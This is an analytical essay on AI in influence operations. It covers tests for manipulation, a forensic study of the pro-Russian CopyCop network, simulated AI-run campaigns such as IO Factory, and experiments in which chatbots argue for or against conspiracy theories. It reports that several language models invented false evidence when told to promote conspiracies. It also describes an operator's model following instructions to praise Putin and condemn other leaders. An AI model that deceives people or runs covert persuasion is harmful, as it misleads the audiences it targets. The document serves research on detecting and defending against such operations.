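# AI in influence work: telling defensive analysis from offensive persuasion

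## Influence work and the tests for telling defence from offence

An influence operation is an organised effort to change what an audience believes or does. It is covert when the people behind it hide who they are. Governments, political parties and firms for hire run such operations. Investigators at social media companies, journalists, academics and government analysts work to find and expose them. Both groups now use AI language models. A model that can sort ten thousand posts by the stories they repeat and the worries they express is as useful for planning a campaign as for uncovering one.

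Defensive analysis finds, explains or exposes manipulation so that people can judge it for themselves. Offensive persuasion tries to move an audience by deceiving it or exploiting its weaknesses. The line between them is hard to draw, and the field's vocabulary does not help much. Nimmo and Hutchins (2023), in *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, complain that writers use "disinformation", "information operations" and "influence operations" interchangeably, though the terms can mean different things. Some definitions also require secrecy, such as the one in *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026), which covers only efforts that rely at least partly on covert activity. A broader definition without that requirement is more useful for drawing the line, because it includes both a signed government campaign and a network of fake accounts without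 deciding in advance which of them is wrong.

Propaganda is an older word for the messages that a government, party or movement spreads to win support for its cause. Such messages may be true or false, signed or anonymous, so the label alone does little to show whether they are deceptive. Persuasion has a broad sense (changing someone's mind by any means) and a narrow one (changing it by offering reasons that the person can weigh). Societies depend on a great deal of persuasion, and *Can AI persuade us?* (Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan) gives marketing and public health campaigns as everyday examples. Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement, for example through deception or by exploiting a vulnerability. The boundary question depends mostly on how manipulation is defined, and philosophers have not agreed on a definition.

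### The chain of tasks

People doing influence work collect posts, identify the narratives in them, study the audience, plan, write, distribute, and measure the results, usually in that order. *AI and the Future of Disinformation Campaigns*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes similar stages in a disinformation campaign, from studying the audience to mobilising it, and likens the campaign to digital marketing with malicious intent.

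| Task | In defensive analysis | In a covert campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting posts | Find traces of a campaign | Find openings for one |
| Analysing narratives | Trace where a false story began and how it changed | Find the stories that already divide people |
| Audience analysis (what people believe, fear and respond to) | Learn who believes the false story, and why | Learn who would believe one, and why |
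| Planning | Decide whom to warn and when | Decide whom to target and when |
| Writing | Draft a correction or an exposé | Draft posts for invented people |
| Distributing | Publish under one's own name | Publish through accounts that pose as independent |
| Measuring | Check whether the false belief receded | Check whether it spread |

Defensive and offensive influence work require the same skills, data and software through the planning stage and for much of the writing. In a model of conflict on social media, van Diggelen, Aidman and colleagues (2025) treat attackers and defenders as two opposed teams of people and AI systems, each running the same loop of observing, acting and observing the result. But attackers can only post, share and like as ordinary users do, whereas defenders can also remove accounts, impose design rules on a platform or even ban it. Using these powers also does harm,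 because people who lose their posts or accounts feel censored.

The columns differ clearly on distribution. Running fake personas, hiding the common control of a set of accounts and faking the appearance of a crowd belong almost only to deception, though undercover reporters and police officers use false identities too. Investigators use the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" when one group runs accounts or sites together while presenting them as independent. The ten-link model that Nimmo and Hutchins based on the work of Meta's threat intelligence teams opens with acquiring assets such as accounts, and then disguising them. Most earlier models open with reconnaissance, but Nimmo and Hutchins reason that an operation probably needs accounts, and some cover for them, before it can look around on social media.

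They also restrict the chain to conduct that an investigator can observe or demonstrate with high confidence, and leave out strategic goals, which outsiders can only guess at. The same limit applies to telling a defender from an attacker. Outsiders can rarely see motive, which would be the natural test, but they can sometimes show that an account uses a false name.

### Measuring spread: the Breakout Scale

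The effects of influence work are hard to measure, both for those who carry it out and for those who defend against it. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm in St Petersburg, secretly organised two opposing rallies in Houston, Texas, one against an Islamic cultural centre and one against that protest. Fewer than a dozen anti-Muslim demonstrators came, along with about 60 opponents, and nobody was hurt. In *The Breakout Scale*, Nimmo (2020) says he first judged the episode a success but later doubted this, because outsiders did not know what the organisers had wanted. Raw counts can also mislead. After a stabbing attack in Sydney in April 2024, users falsely accused a student and mentioned his name about 72,000 times, but van Diggelen and colleagues note that many of those posts were attempts to debunk the accusation.

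Nimmo's answer was to measure how far content travels and to leave its effect on opinion aside. His Breakout Scale sorts operations into six categories:

1. The content stays in one community on one platform.
2. It spreads to other communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading on any.
3. It spreads among several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media pick it up.
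5. Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people repeat it.
6. It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

In 2020, Nimmo placed the pro-Chinese network Spamouflage Dragon in category two. It had hundreds of accounts and channels on three platforms, but only other members of the network reacted to its posts. An Iranian operation reached category four when Reuters briefly reported a false story about Qatar's World Cup preparations from a website the operators had faked. Even a high category shows only potential impact, because a politician may repeat a planted claim in a debate and convince nobody.

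The scale is still in use, and EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* lists it among current methods. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* develops the main criticism of it, that it suits operations that seek viral reach but misses those that build relationships inside a community. The scale does not help distinguish defence from offence, and Nimmo did not design it to. He meant it to apply to any actor, including governments in their official communications, so a health ministry's correction that led to a new law would rank as high as a hoax that did the same.

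### Dual use without an owner

Nearly every link in the chain is therefore dual use, meaning that it can serve both protective and harmful ends. In biology, the knowledge that lets a laboratory design a vaccine against a virus can also help someone make the virus more dangerous. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, note that AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts how proteins fold, can help people discover treatments but also design harmful agents. In computer security, pattern-recognition software can help a defender spot an intruder or help the intruder avoid detection. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah argue that, with a few exceptions, whether a system favours attack or defence depends mostly on how people develop, deploy and control it.

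Both fields still have working arrangements. A company that wants to test its network hires people to break in and signs a contract that states which machines they may attack and when. Running the same commands without the contract is usually a crime. The difference is the owner's consent, which a third party can check by reading the contract. When the testers find a flaw, the owner can usually fix it. Biology depends more on physical control, because dangerous work tends to need particular organisms, equipment and licensed laboratories, which regulators can track.

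Influence has no target system of this kind. Nobody owns a town's beliefs, so nobody, not even the mayor, can authorise a contractor to practise deceiving its residents. Volunteers can consent to a persuasion experiment, but not on behalf of their neighbours, and telling people exactly how they will be deceived tends to make the deception fail. Vulnerabilities are also harder to repair. If an analyst learns what a district's residents fear, no software update will remove that fear. Corsi and colleagues observe that exploiting an existing vulnerability generally takes less coordination than a comprehensive defence, and this seems especially true where the vulnerability is a fear.

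No owner's authorization can settle whether influence work is defensive or offensive, so anyone who wants to tell them apart has to ask which kinds of influence wrong the person being influenced.

### What makes influence manipulative

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), Robert Noggle's survey for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is the usual starting point. It opens with a list of familiar tactics that includes charm, exaggeration, guilt trips, nagging, peer pressure and making someone doubt her own judgement. People readily call all of these manipulation, but what they have in common is much less obvious.

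One possible test for manipulation is secrecy. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence a person's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting vulnerabilities in how she makes them. This fits covert campaigns closely. A reader who mistakes a paid operator for a neighbour cannot allow for the operator's interests because she does not know about them. Guilt trips are a problem for this test, because the target usually knows exactly what is going on and they work anyway. *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) uses this case to argue that manipulation need not be hidden, and adds that unnoticed influence need not be manipulative, as when a nurse assists in a patient's operation without her noticing. Defenders of the secrecy view can reply that someone who recognises a guilt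 trip and gives in has either acted on a bad reason or had no real choice, and that the second case is coercion. This reply preserves the definition but makes "manipulation" somewhat narrower than it is in ordinary use.

Noggle's own account, first set out in 1996, defines manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. These ideals are that beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice at hand, and emotions should suit the situation. Iago manipulates Othello in this sense by giving him false beliefs, unwarranted suspicion and irrational jealousy. Nagging is harder for the account to explain, because parents who finally buy a teenager a phone to get some peace may not have acquired any false belief or misplaced emotion. Noggle answered in 2025 that such pressure works by getting people to act against their better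 judgement, which is also a kind of mistake. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he grants that it remains to be seen whether this answer will prove convincing.

Noggle (2021) points out in *Manipulation in Politics* that accounts of this type typically depend on what the manipulator himself regards as a bad reason. This makes them hard to apply to politics, where dozens of people may work on a single campaign advertisement and it is unclear whose opinion of the reasons in it should count.

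Gorin (2014) argues in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* that one person can manipulate another while offering only good reasons or sound arguments. In one of his examples, a candidate who doubts the existence of God quotes Scripture at public appearances to win religious voters. The trick succeeds only if they infer from the quotations that he shares their values, so it works through their reasoning instead of bypassing it the way people imagine hypnosis or subliminal advertising does. In another example, a man who stands to inherit from his cousin leads him to a fatal decision using only strong philosophical arguments, chosen because he knows what the cousin will conclude from them. Gorin's second case also counts against the weaker claim that manipulators must at least subvert reason when they don't bypass it.

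Some philosophers have stopped looking for a definition. Shlomo Cohen argued in 2025 that manipulation is a cluster concept, with clear cases at one end, clearly innocent influence at the other and no sharp boundary between them. Anne Barnhill has suggested something more practical for applied ethics, which is to find the specific feature of an influence that provokes the charge of manipulation and ask whether influence of that sort is a problem. (Legislators need firmer wording, and the European Union's ban on manipulative AI has its own.)

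### Four tests

If one follows Barnhill's advice, the disputed cases yield four features to check. The first is truth, meaning whether the content is accurate, which comes from Noggle's ideal for belief. The second is openness, meaning whether the senders disclose who they are, which comes from the secrecy view. The third is method, meaning whether the influence gives people reasons or exploits a weakness. This test keeps the plausible part of the idea of bypassing reason, and it also covers guilt trips and nagging, which can be both honest and open.

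Authority (who acts, on whom, and with whose permission) has a different origin from the other tests, because a definition of manipulation cannot show when someone may manipulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Most people would excuse him, even if they might wish he had found a more ethical way, but few would excuse the same tactics against a voter.

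None of the tests is enough alone. Accurate statements often mislead. Gorin describes a doctor who wants a ninety-year-old patient to stop demanding an expensive treatment, so he tells her that 10 percent of patients do not survive it. If he had told her that 90 percent survive, which is equally true, she would have kept demanding it. In 2016 Russian military intelligence stole thousands of emails from the Democratic National Committee and offered them to journalists through an invented "hacktivist". Checking whether the emails were genuine would not have exposed the deception about who was supplying them.

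Disclosure is also an unreliable test. Lyndon Johnson's 1964 "Daisy" advertisement showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion, and insinuated that his opponent, Barry Goldwater, was likely to start a nuclear war. Its purpose was plain to viewers, and Noggle finds it hard to see anything deceptive in its appeal to fear, yet people often treat it as a textbook case of political manipulation. The disclosure test also produces false alarms, since a dissident who posts under a pseudonym to stay out of prison would fail it.

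An appeal to emotion is not enough to condemn a message. Noggle mentions Churchill's wartime speeches and government warnings about smoking, which are meant to stir emotion but which hardly anyone would call manipulative. The political theorist Keith Dowding has proposed a finer criterion, that speakers should offer only reasons they accept themselves and arouse only emotions they share on the same grounds. This rules out Gorin's candidate who appeals to Scripture, and a politician who presents immigrants as criminals when his real worry is that they will vote for the other party. It does not rule out a fanatic who sincerely believes his false claims, so the truth test is still necessary for him.

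Officials can have lawful authority and still manipulate people. Gorin imagines elected officials who use a compliant press to frighten the public, so that a bill that tightens their grip on power can pass as a security measure. A democratic government that manipulates its own voters may even weaken the authority it needs to pass the authority test, because, as Noggle observes, manipulation appears to undermine the consent on which democratic legitimacy depends.

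### One report, two users

Suppose an analyst surveys the residents of a voting district, reads their public posts and writes a report on the false claims about voting that they believe. The most common is a wrong closing time for the polling stations. First-time voters are the most likely to believe it, partly because they worry that staff will turn them away.

The district's election office commissioned the report and acts on it by sending first-time voters a notice with the correct hours, under its own name, with a telephone number for anyone who wants to check. This notice passes all four tests. The content is accurate, the source is plain, and the method is to give people a fact they can verify, which calms their worry rather than exploiting it. The office also has the authority to send it, because it has a legal duty to run the election and these are its voters. The same notice would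 fail if the head of the office sent it only to streets that favour the governing party. It would still be accurate and signed, and the method would look respectable to each person who received it. But choosing the recipients that way would fail the authority test, because nobody has given an election office permission to help one side.

Now suppose a covert campaign obtains the same report. Its operators repeat the wrong closing time through accounts that pose as local residents, and aim the posts at the anxious first-time voters. They fail every test because the claim is false, the accounts hide who runs them, the posts exploit a fear, and nobody with any standing asked them to act. A more careful campaign might post only true stories about long queues. It would pass the test of truth but fail those of openness and method, since the operators would still be hiding who they are and would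 have chosen the stories to keep people at home. The philosopher Claudia Mills, whom Noggle quotes, describes this attitude as an interest in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers".

The report is word for word the same in all of these versions. When the analyst or a language model writes it, no message exists yet, so nobody can examine one for truth, openness or method. Only the authority test can be applied. It depends on who is asking and on whose behalf, and the analyst often has little evidence of either beyond the client's word. AI companies that write usage rules for their models face the same lack of evidence whenever a customer asks only for audience analysis.

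## Research tools built for defenders: propaganda forensics and simulated campaigns

Academic researchers usually choose their own questions, so they do not have to guess what a client wants. But once they publish a method, data or software, anyone can use it. Several recent papers on AI and influence operations are presented as help for defenders. How much they would also help an attacker depends on what the researchers built and how much of it they released.

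### Taking a real campaign apart

Storm-1516 is a pro-Russian influence operation that spreads invented or reworked news, largely through CopyCop, a network of websites that pose as news outlets. According to *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), a report by Insikt Group, the research arm of the security company Recorded Future, the operators set up more than 300 sites between January and September 2025, very likely with support from Russian military intelligence. Insikt Group also found evidence that the operators ran their own language models instead of relying on Western AI services.

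In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) worked backwards from 2,646 French texts taken from 84 of the network's websites and dating from the year to December 2025. They compared these with 2,385 articles on similar subjects from SIPA Ouest-France, a newspaper group whose staff helped write the paper and whose main daily the campaign had impersonated. The propaganda corpus is not a random sample, because the sites were already going offline and the team collected what it could still reach.

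To measure style, the researchers used VAGO, a program that looks for words on fixed lists. Its objectivity score is O / (O + S), where O counts names, dates, numbers and some harmless kinds of vagueness, such as approximation, and S counts first-person words and vague terms that tend to express an opinion. The newspapers averaged 0.74 and the network 0.55, and the newspapers scored higher in 19 of 20 topics. To measure sourcing, the researchers calculated the share of sentences that contain a quotation, which was 0.32 for the newspapers and 0.11 for the network. They then used three language models and a word list to rate sentiment, and all four sets of ratings were more negative for the network. Ratings from the one model specially trained for the task also showed the network's articles becoming more negative towards the end. An article about thefts of expensive bicycles, for instance,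 accuses the French government of making a critical economic situation worse.

It is hard to know how much of this is due to propaganda itself. Icard and colleagues acknowledge that the two corpora also differ in whether a machine wrote the text and in how many publishers they cover. They report averages for each corpus but no error rate for single articles, so their figures do not show how often the measures would wrongly flag a gloomy opinion column as part of a campaign.

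The operators' carelessness provided better evidence. One published article opens with the model's checklist of how it followed ten instructions, including to condemn the French and Ukrainian presidents, speak well of Vladimir Putin and not mention other media. The team used another language model to search the corpus for similar traces, and it flagged 238 articles, about 9 percent of the total, on 50 of the 84 sites. Nobody compared its findings with a human reading, so these counts are approximate. The network also recycled text more than the newspapers did. Nearly 10 percent of its articles shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5 percent in the newspapers.

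The checklist is a rare written record of part of an operation's strategic goal. It also makes the method test easy to apply, because the article containing it is about Jeffrey Epstein, yet the model added criticism of Ukraine's president. The rule against mentioning other media probably also explains some of the missing quotations, which gives the style measures more weight than they would have alone.

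### Naming the model behind a text

Insikt Group had attributed the articles to models from the Llama 3 family, which Meta released as open-weight models. (An open-weight model is one that people can download and run without the developer's supervision.) Icard and colleagues tested this with RAIDAR, a method that relies on a habit of language models. When asked to rewrite a text, they tend to change machine-written prose less than human prose. The researchers scored each rewrite as

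similarity = 1 − (character edits ÷ length of the longer text),

so that 1 means the model changed nothing. If Insikt Group was right, Llama 3 models should have altered the network's articles less than the newspapers'.

Seven models each rewrote both corpora with seven different prompts. All three Llama models showed the predicted gap. So did Mistral, an open-weight model from a French company, and Zephyr, which derives from it, although nobody had suspected either. Mistral showed the widest gap. Google's Gemma showed the reverse pattern, and Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, showed no significant difference.

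This supports the Llama attribution only weakly. RAIDAR was designed to separate machine text from human text, so several models might show a gap if any machine had written the articles. The gap was also small. The source corpus accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in scores, and with some 5,000 texts even slight differences become statistically significant. Icard and colleagues conclude that Llama and Mistral models share a signal and that the test does not single out one family. They do not report how often attributions are wrong.

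Researchers do report error rates for the classifiers they build for this purpose. *MELD* (2026) presents a detector of AI-generated text that picked the right model family out of seven with 91.9 percent accuracy, or about one mistake in twelve. One of the seven answers was always correct in the test material, which an investigator cannot assume about a real text. Users can have the detector skip doubtful cases, which raises its accuracy but leaves more texts without an answer. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) includes harder conditions, such as texts in which a model revised or continued a person's writing. This is closer to what CopyCop did with press articles.

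Even a certain match with Llama 3 would not show who used it, because anyone can download the model. Insikt Group's case against the operators relies partly on other evidence, such as shared web hosting. But knowing which model was used helps defenders rule out measures that won't work, such as closing accounts, because no AI company can close the account of someone who runs a model on their own machine.

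### IO Factory: a campaign with a simulated audience

Forensic work can begin only after a campaign has run and someone has noticed it. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) present a system meant to let researchers study campaigns before they happen. It runs an influence operation from start to finish on a simulated social network.

Before a run, the researchers choose a belief, which way the campaign should push it, and the rules that decide who sees what. The main experiments had 10,000 simulated users, whom the paper calls civilians, and 1,000 operators who posed as ordinary accounts. Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, played these roles. A manager agent that never posted privately guided the operators. The campaign's ten phases included studying the population, devising stories, spreading them and adjusting to the results. Meanwhile, civilians read their feeds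 and wrote their own posts.

The output is a record of every action, of who saw each post and of what happened to that person's belief, which the system stores as a number from 0 to 10. An AI judge rates each post that a civilian encounters, and the belief then moves by

Δ = p · τ · u · r · λ · d · γ.

Here p is how persuasive the judge finds the post, τ is the civilian's trust in its source, u is a weight for that civilian, r adjusts for repetition, λ is how readily this belief changes, d is the direction in which the post points, and γ is the judge's confidence. The researchers then repeat the run without operators or manager and compare average beliefs at the start and the end:

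lift = q · [(active end − active start) − (baseline end − baseline start)].

The sign q is +1 if the campaign is meant to raise the belief and −1 if it is meant to lower it, so a positive lift always means that the belief moved in the intended direction.

Over 13 pairs of runs, one campaign raised both support for eating insects and trust in Russia by about 0.13. A separate campaign to lower trust in public institutions had an effect of 0.34. All three results were statistically significant, but I would expect that almost regardless of how real people behave.

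The formula moves beliefs in the direction of the relevant posts, and only the active runs contained a thousand operators all posting in the chosen direction, so some lift was almost guaranteed.

Olejnik and colleagues did not compare the AI judge with human raters or fit the simulated network to a real one, and they state that their results "do not estimate real-world persuasion". Olejnik, the first author, makes a bolder claim in *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation*, writing that AI systems can now operate the whole campaign. That is true of a platform where the manager gets regular readings of how the population's beliefs are moving, but real operators do not get such readings. Experiments on people are needed to establish whether chatbots change human minds.

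In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested the realism of a simulation of 100 channels on the messaging service Telegram that post about the conflicts in Gaza and Iran. The simulation drew on data from March to May 2025, and they compared it with the same channels' actual activity from June to August. The simulated channels followed the daily rise and fall of attention to the conflict well, with a correlation of 0.86, against 0.64 for a simpler statistical model. But when war between Iran and Israel broke out in June, real posting about the conflict rose almost elevenfold on the first day, while simulated posting only doubled.

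The simulated channels were also about 40 times as uniform as the real ones, by the researchers' measure of shared meaning. A detector that had picked out a planted campaign perfectly in real data did little better than guessing in the simulation, mainly because every ordinary channel there already looked coordinated. IO Factory also uses one model for all its civilians, so a defence's success or failure there may not carry over to a real platform.

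The system could still help defenders. Olejnik suggests that testers could add moderation, a changed recommendation system or a counter-campaign and trace how each one alters the outcome. However, the published experiments contain no defender, and Olejnik leaves such scenarios to future work. The simulations in *Execution and assessment of agentic influence operations in simulated social networks* (Buitrago López, Montoro Aguilera and colleagues, 2026) did include counter-messaging, so Olejnik's omission of a defender was a choice of priorities.

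The IO Factory paper has no ethics section, no link to code, and no terms for who may use the system, but it expresses the hope that IO Factory will become shared research infrastructure. Olejnik writes that the system can pursue "any change aimed at a population that can be represented and measured", a capability that would interest attackers as much as defenders.

### 134,136 attacks on press releases

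In *Building Resilient Information Ecosystems*, Kao, Panasyuk and colleagues (2025) produced hostile text in bulk without simulating an audience. They collected 972 press releases from ten US government bodies and laboratories, most of them in defence or intelligence. They then had GPT-4, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 each write attacks on every release using each of 23 persuasion techniques, once as a press statement and once as a social media post, for a total of 134,136 texts. The techniques come from a 2023 research competition on detecting persuasion in news articles, and include appeals to fear, straw men, guilt by association and casting doubt.

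Kao and colleagues used a dictionary of moral terms to see which values the attacks invoked. GPT-4 and Gemma 2 relied most on words about care and protection, while Llama 3.1 used words about loyalty slightly more. The work is meant to help agencies anticipate attacks and prepare messages that withstand them. Kao and colleagues did not train a detector, though their texts could be used to train one because each is labeled with a technique. However, they don't report checking whether the models used the assigned technique.

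It is also unclear what such a detector would detect. The list includes "doubt", "appeal to hypocrisy" and "questioning the reputation", and citizens who criticise a defence department use all three, often with good reason. Software that learned from these examples would recognise hostile rhetoric about an agency, but it could not tell whether the criticism was accurate or whether its author was hiding their identity, so it could not apply the tests of truth and openness. An agency could use it against a covert campaign or against a newspaper with a fair complaint, and only the authority test, applied to the agency itself, distinguishes those uses.

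### Steady personas as a clue

A year before IO Factory, Olejnik tested whether small models on ordinary hardware can stay in character as a political persona (*AI Propaganda factories with language models*, 2025). He gave four models eight personas, each with an ideology, a tone and a manner of speaking. The models replied to 180 discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. He worked offline with old threads, unlike the University of Zurich team that tested AI comments on the forum's users without their knowledge.

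The models wrote 11,520 replies and refused none of the requests. Another AI model, acting as judge, scored how well each reply fitted its persona, and the typical score was above 4 out of 5. The choice of persona affected the results more than the model did. When the models had to answer a counter-argument, the personas at the political extremes became more extreme. The share of their replies that the judge rated strongly ideological rose from 42–64 percent, depending on the model, to 69–85 percent.

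This steadiness is useful to an operator, who needs an invented person to stay believable for months. Olejnik argues that it also gives defenders something to look for, because an account that keeps the same stance and rhetoric in every setting may be automated. A persona's ideological consistency score typically varied across topics by about 6 percent of its average, though the least steady persona's varied by 23 percent.

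The study has no human comparison group, so it cannot show that people vary more than the models do. Committed activists may well sound the same from one thread to the next. One of the four writing models also served as the judge, which is another reason for caution. For now the signal is a reasonable hypothesis, but it doesn't justify removing an account.

### Whether to build the generator

Testing such a hypothesis requires knowing which accounts are fake, and real platforms almost never provide that data. Researchers often use lists of accounts that platforms have removed, but Antonakaki and Ioannidis note that these lists are incomplete and biased towards campaigns that platforms already know how to catch. Telegram publishes no such list, so the two researchers used a language model to write campaigns and planted them in a copy of real Telegram data. Several standard detectors worked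 only against the kind of campaign their designers had in mind. A detector that compares the meaning of posts did much better, but it also struggled with the hardest cases.

Because the researchers knew which channels were fake, they could also count the ordinary channels a detector wrongly flagged. In the hardest case, a setting that caught 80 percent of the planted channels also flagged about 17 percent of the ordinary ones. It flagged 27 percent of the channels aligned with Iran, 2 percent of the Palestinian and Arab ones and none of the Israeli ones. During the June war, another detector flagged five of the eight Israeli channels. Measuring such bias seems the strongest reason to make attack data. Without that data, a platform could silence a political community by relying on a detector whose bias nobody had measured.

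An obvious objection to these tools is that software that writes convincing test campaigns can also write real ones, and anyone can delete the "synthetic" label. Olejnik replies that the capability is already public, since anyone can download a small model that is good enough. He would have governments put less effort into restricting access and more into detection and attribution. CopyCop is evidence that the capability is already public, since its operators didn't need a research paper to run their campaign.

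The argument that the parts are already available is a fair defence of publishing measurements of small models, but a much weaker defence of releasing a working integrated system such as IO Factory. Olejnik himself wrote in 2025 that durable covert influence was still held back by "integration effort rather than basic capability". *Cheap Tricks*, a report from the social network analysis company Graphika, finds that AI has given real operations, including CopyCop, more speed and scale while the quality of their content remains low.

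Researchers have tried several compromises between releasing everything and building nothing. IO Factory's results, design and formulas have been published, but so far its software has not. This gives an attacker less to use, but outsiders cannot rerun the experiments, and they would want to examine the AI judge on which the findings heavily depend. Kao and colleagues describe their prompt only in outline because they see its disclosure as the main ethical risk. Withholding the prompt seems to offer little protection, since the list of techniques is public, two of the three models are open-weight, and the finished texts, which they offer as a resource for research, could serve as examples for a new generator.

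Icard and colleagues avoided the problem by publishing propaganda that already existed. Their corpus is public, with a warning not to treat it as a source of facts, and the websites it came from have shut down. It gives no one a new way to produce propaganda. But a detector trained on it can learn only about a campaign that investigators have already caught, which is the same bias that makers of synthetic data are trying to avoid.

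NATO StratCom COE's *AI in Precision Persuasion*, by contrast, prints its prompts for audience analysis in an annex, including one for sorting user profiles into groups and one for rating how agreeable people are. Researchers at the centre, which studies strategic communications, played the attacker to learn what real attackers could do. These prompts produce the kind of report that served the election office and the covert campaign equally well, so they aren't necessarily safer than a persuasion prompt just because they don't generate a message.

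Antonakaki and Ioannidis take the most careful approach to release. They publish the detector code, the settings and the labels that show which channels were fake, but they withhold the campaign texts and prompts and share the generator with researchers only on request. Every story in their campaigns is fictional and concerns invented organisations or vague rumours, so a leak would do little damage to real people or organisations. The detector could also help an operator, but far less than the generator would.

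Under this arrangement, other people can check the published scores using the labels alone, but defenders who want to train a new detector that reads what the posts say have to ask for the texts. The paper gives no criteria for who counts as a researcher, so two computer scientists have to apply the authority test to whoever writes to them. Their institutions may offer little help, because university ethics boards mainly protect the people who take part in a study, and a simulated campaign has no participants.

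## Chatbots that argue people out of false beliefs, and into them

In IO Factory, a formula determined how the simulated users' beliefs changed. Real people can ignore a chatbot, argue back or leave, so several teams have had volunteers talk to one and rate their beliefs before and after. For the boundary question, it matters most whether this kind of persuasion favours the truth. If people were much easier to persuade of accurate beliefs than of false ones, a chatbot that argues with evidence would help defenders more than attackers.

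### Talking believers out of a conspiracy theory

Psychologists have often explained belief in conspiracy theories by the needs it meets, such as certainty or control. On that view, evidence should barely affect it. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier rebuttals had failed because they were too general. Believers often know a lot about their theory and differ in the evidence they rely on, so a standard rebuttal can miss what convinced a particular person. A language model can respond to whatever that person brings up.

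The researchers asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, condensed each description into one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then had a three-round conversation with the model, lasting 8.4 minutes on average. The model argued against the theory with a randomly chosen group and discussed something unrelated with a control group. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI. The model received each person's reasons and rating in advance and was instructed to "very effectively persuade" them.

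In the first experiment, belief fell 16.8 points further in the treatment group than in the control group, and in the second, larger one, it fell 12.3 points further. Both are drops of roughly a fifth from where believers started. In the first experiment, 27 percent of those who had the debunking conversation ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 percent of the control group. The researchers contacted these participants again after ten days and two months and found no significant rebound. The effect was smaller, about 6 points, among people who said the theory was extremely important to how they saw the world.

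These figures are from 2024, and the paper has since needed a correction. In June 2026 the journal *Science* warned readers that the team had applied its screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset (Phelan, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*). Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data that September. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and the average reduction is still about 20 percent. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says that he and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

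Other experiments have extended this work to different beliefs and models. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, recruited 1,224 believers, and conversations with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet weakened their beliefs. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, studied theories only days old. An earlier version of the paper describes conversations with 789 US adults just after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. Responding quickly can matter a lot. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, recalls the arson attacks on phone masts in 2020 that followed rumours about 5G and the coronavirus, and reports that the chatbots can counter such theories while they are still emerging.

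Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the conversations work even when people take the AI for a human, so the effect does not seem to depend on deference to a machine they think of as neutral. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (2026), which used Claude Sonnet 4, concludes that the effect arises despite the AI label and not because of it. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the debunking conversation with 1,297 participants, and the effect survived most of the changes. These results suggest that the content of the arguments causes the effect, which is encouraging for defenders, but they leave open whether the content has to be true.

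### The same method in reverse

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had chatbots argue for and against conspiracy theories. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a theory they were unsure about. The researchers kept only people whose confidence in the theory lay between 25 and 75 out of 100, because committed believers and committed sceptics differ in too many other ways for a fair comparison. They randomly assigned each person a model instructed to argue either that the theory was true or that it was false. The instructions were otherwise identical, and in three of the four experiments they allowed the model to invent evidence.

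The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with almost no safeguards. It raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a conspiracy theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against one. The difference in size between these effects was not statistically significant. The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o, which promoted conspiracy theories just as readily. Another AI model with web access checked the claims made in support of a theory, and the last column of the table gives the share it rated false.

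| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with almost no safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to stay accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

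The last three rows come from the fourth experiment, which tested some of the most advanced models of early 2026. The experiment also included OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which behaved quite differently. When told to promote a theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5 percent of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6 percent. Belief fell by 14 points, and only 3.6 percent of the model's supporting claims were false. Four companies had released these models with their usual safety settings, so the contrast probably reflects what each company trained its model to do rather than a general limit on what AI can argue.

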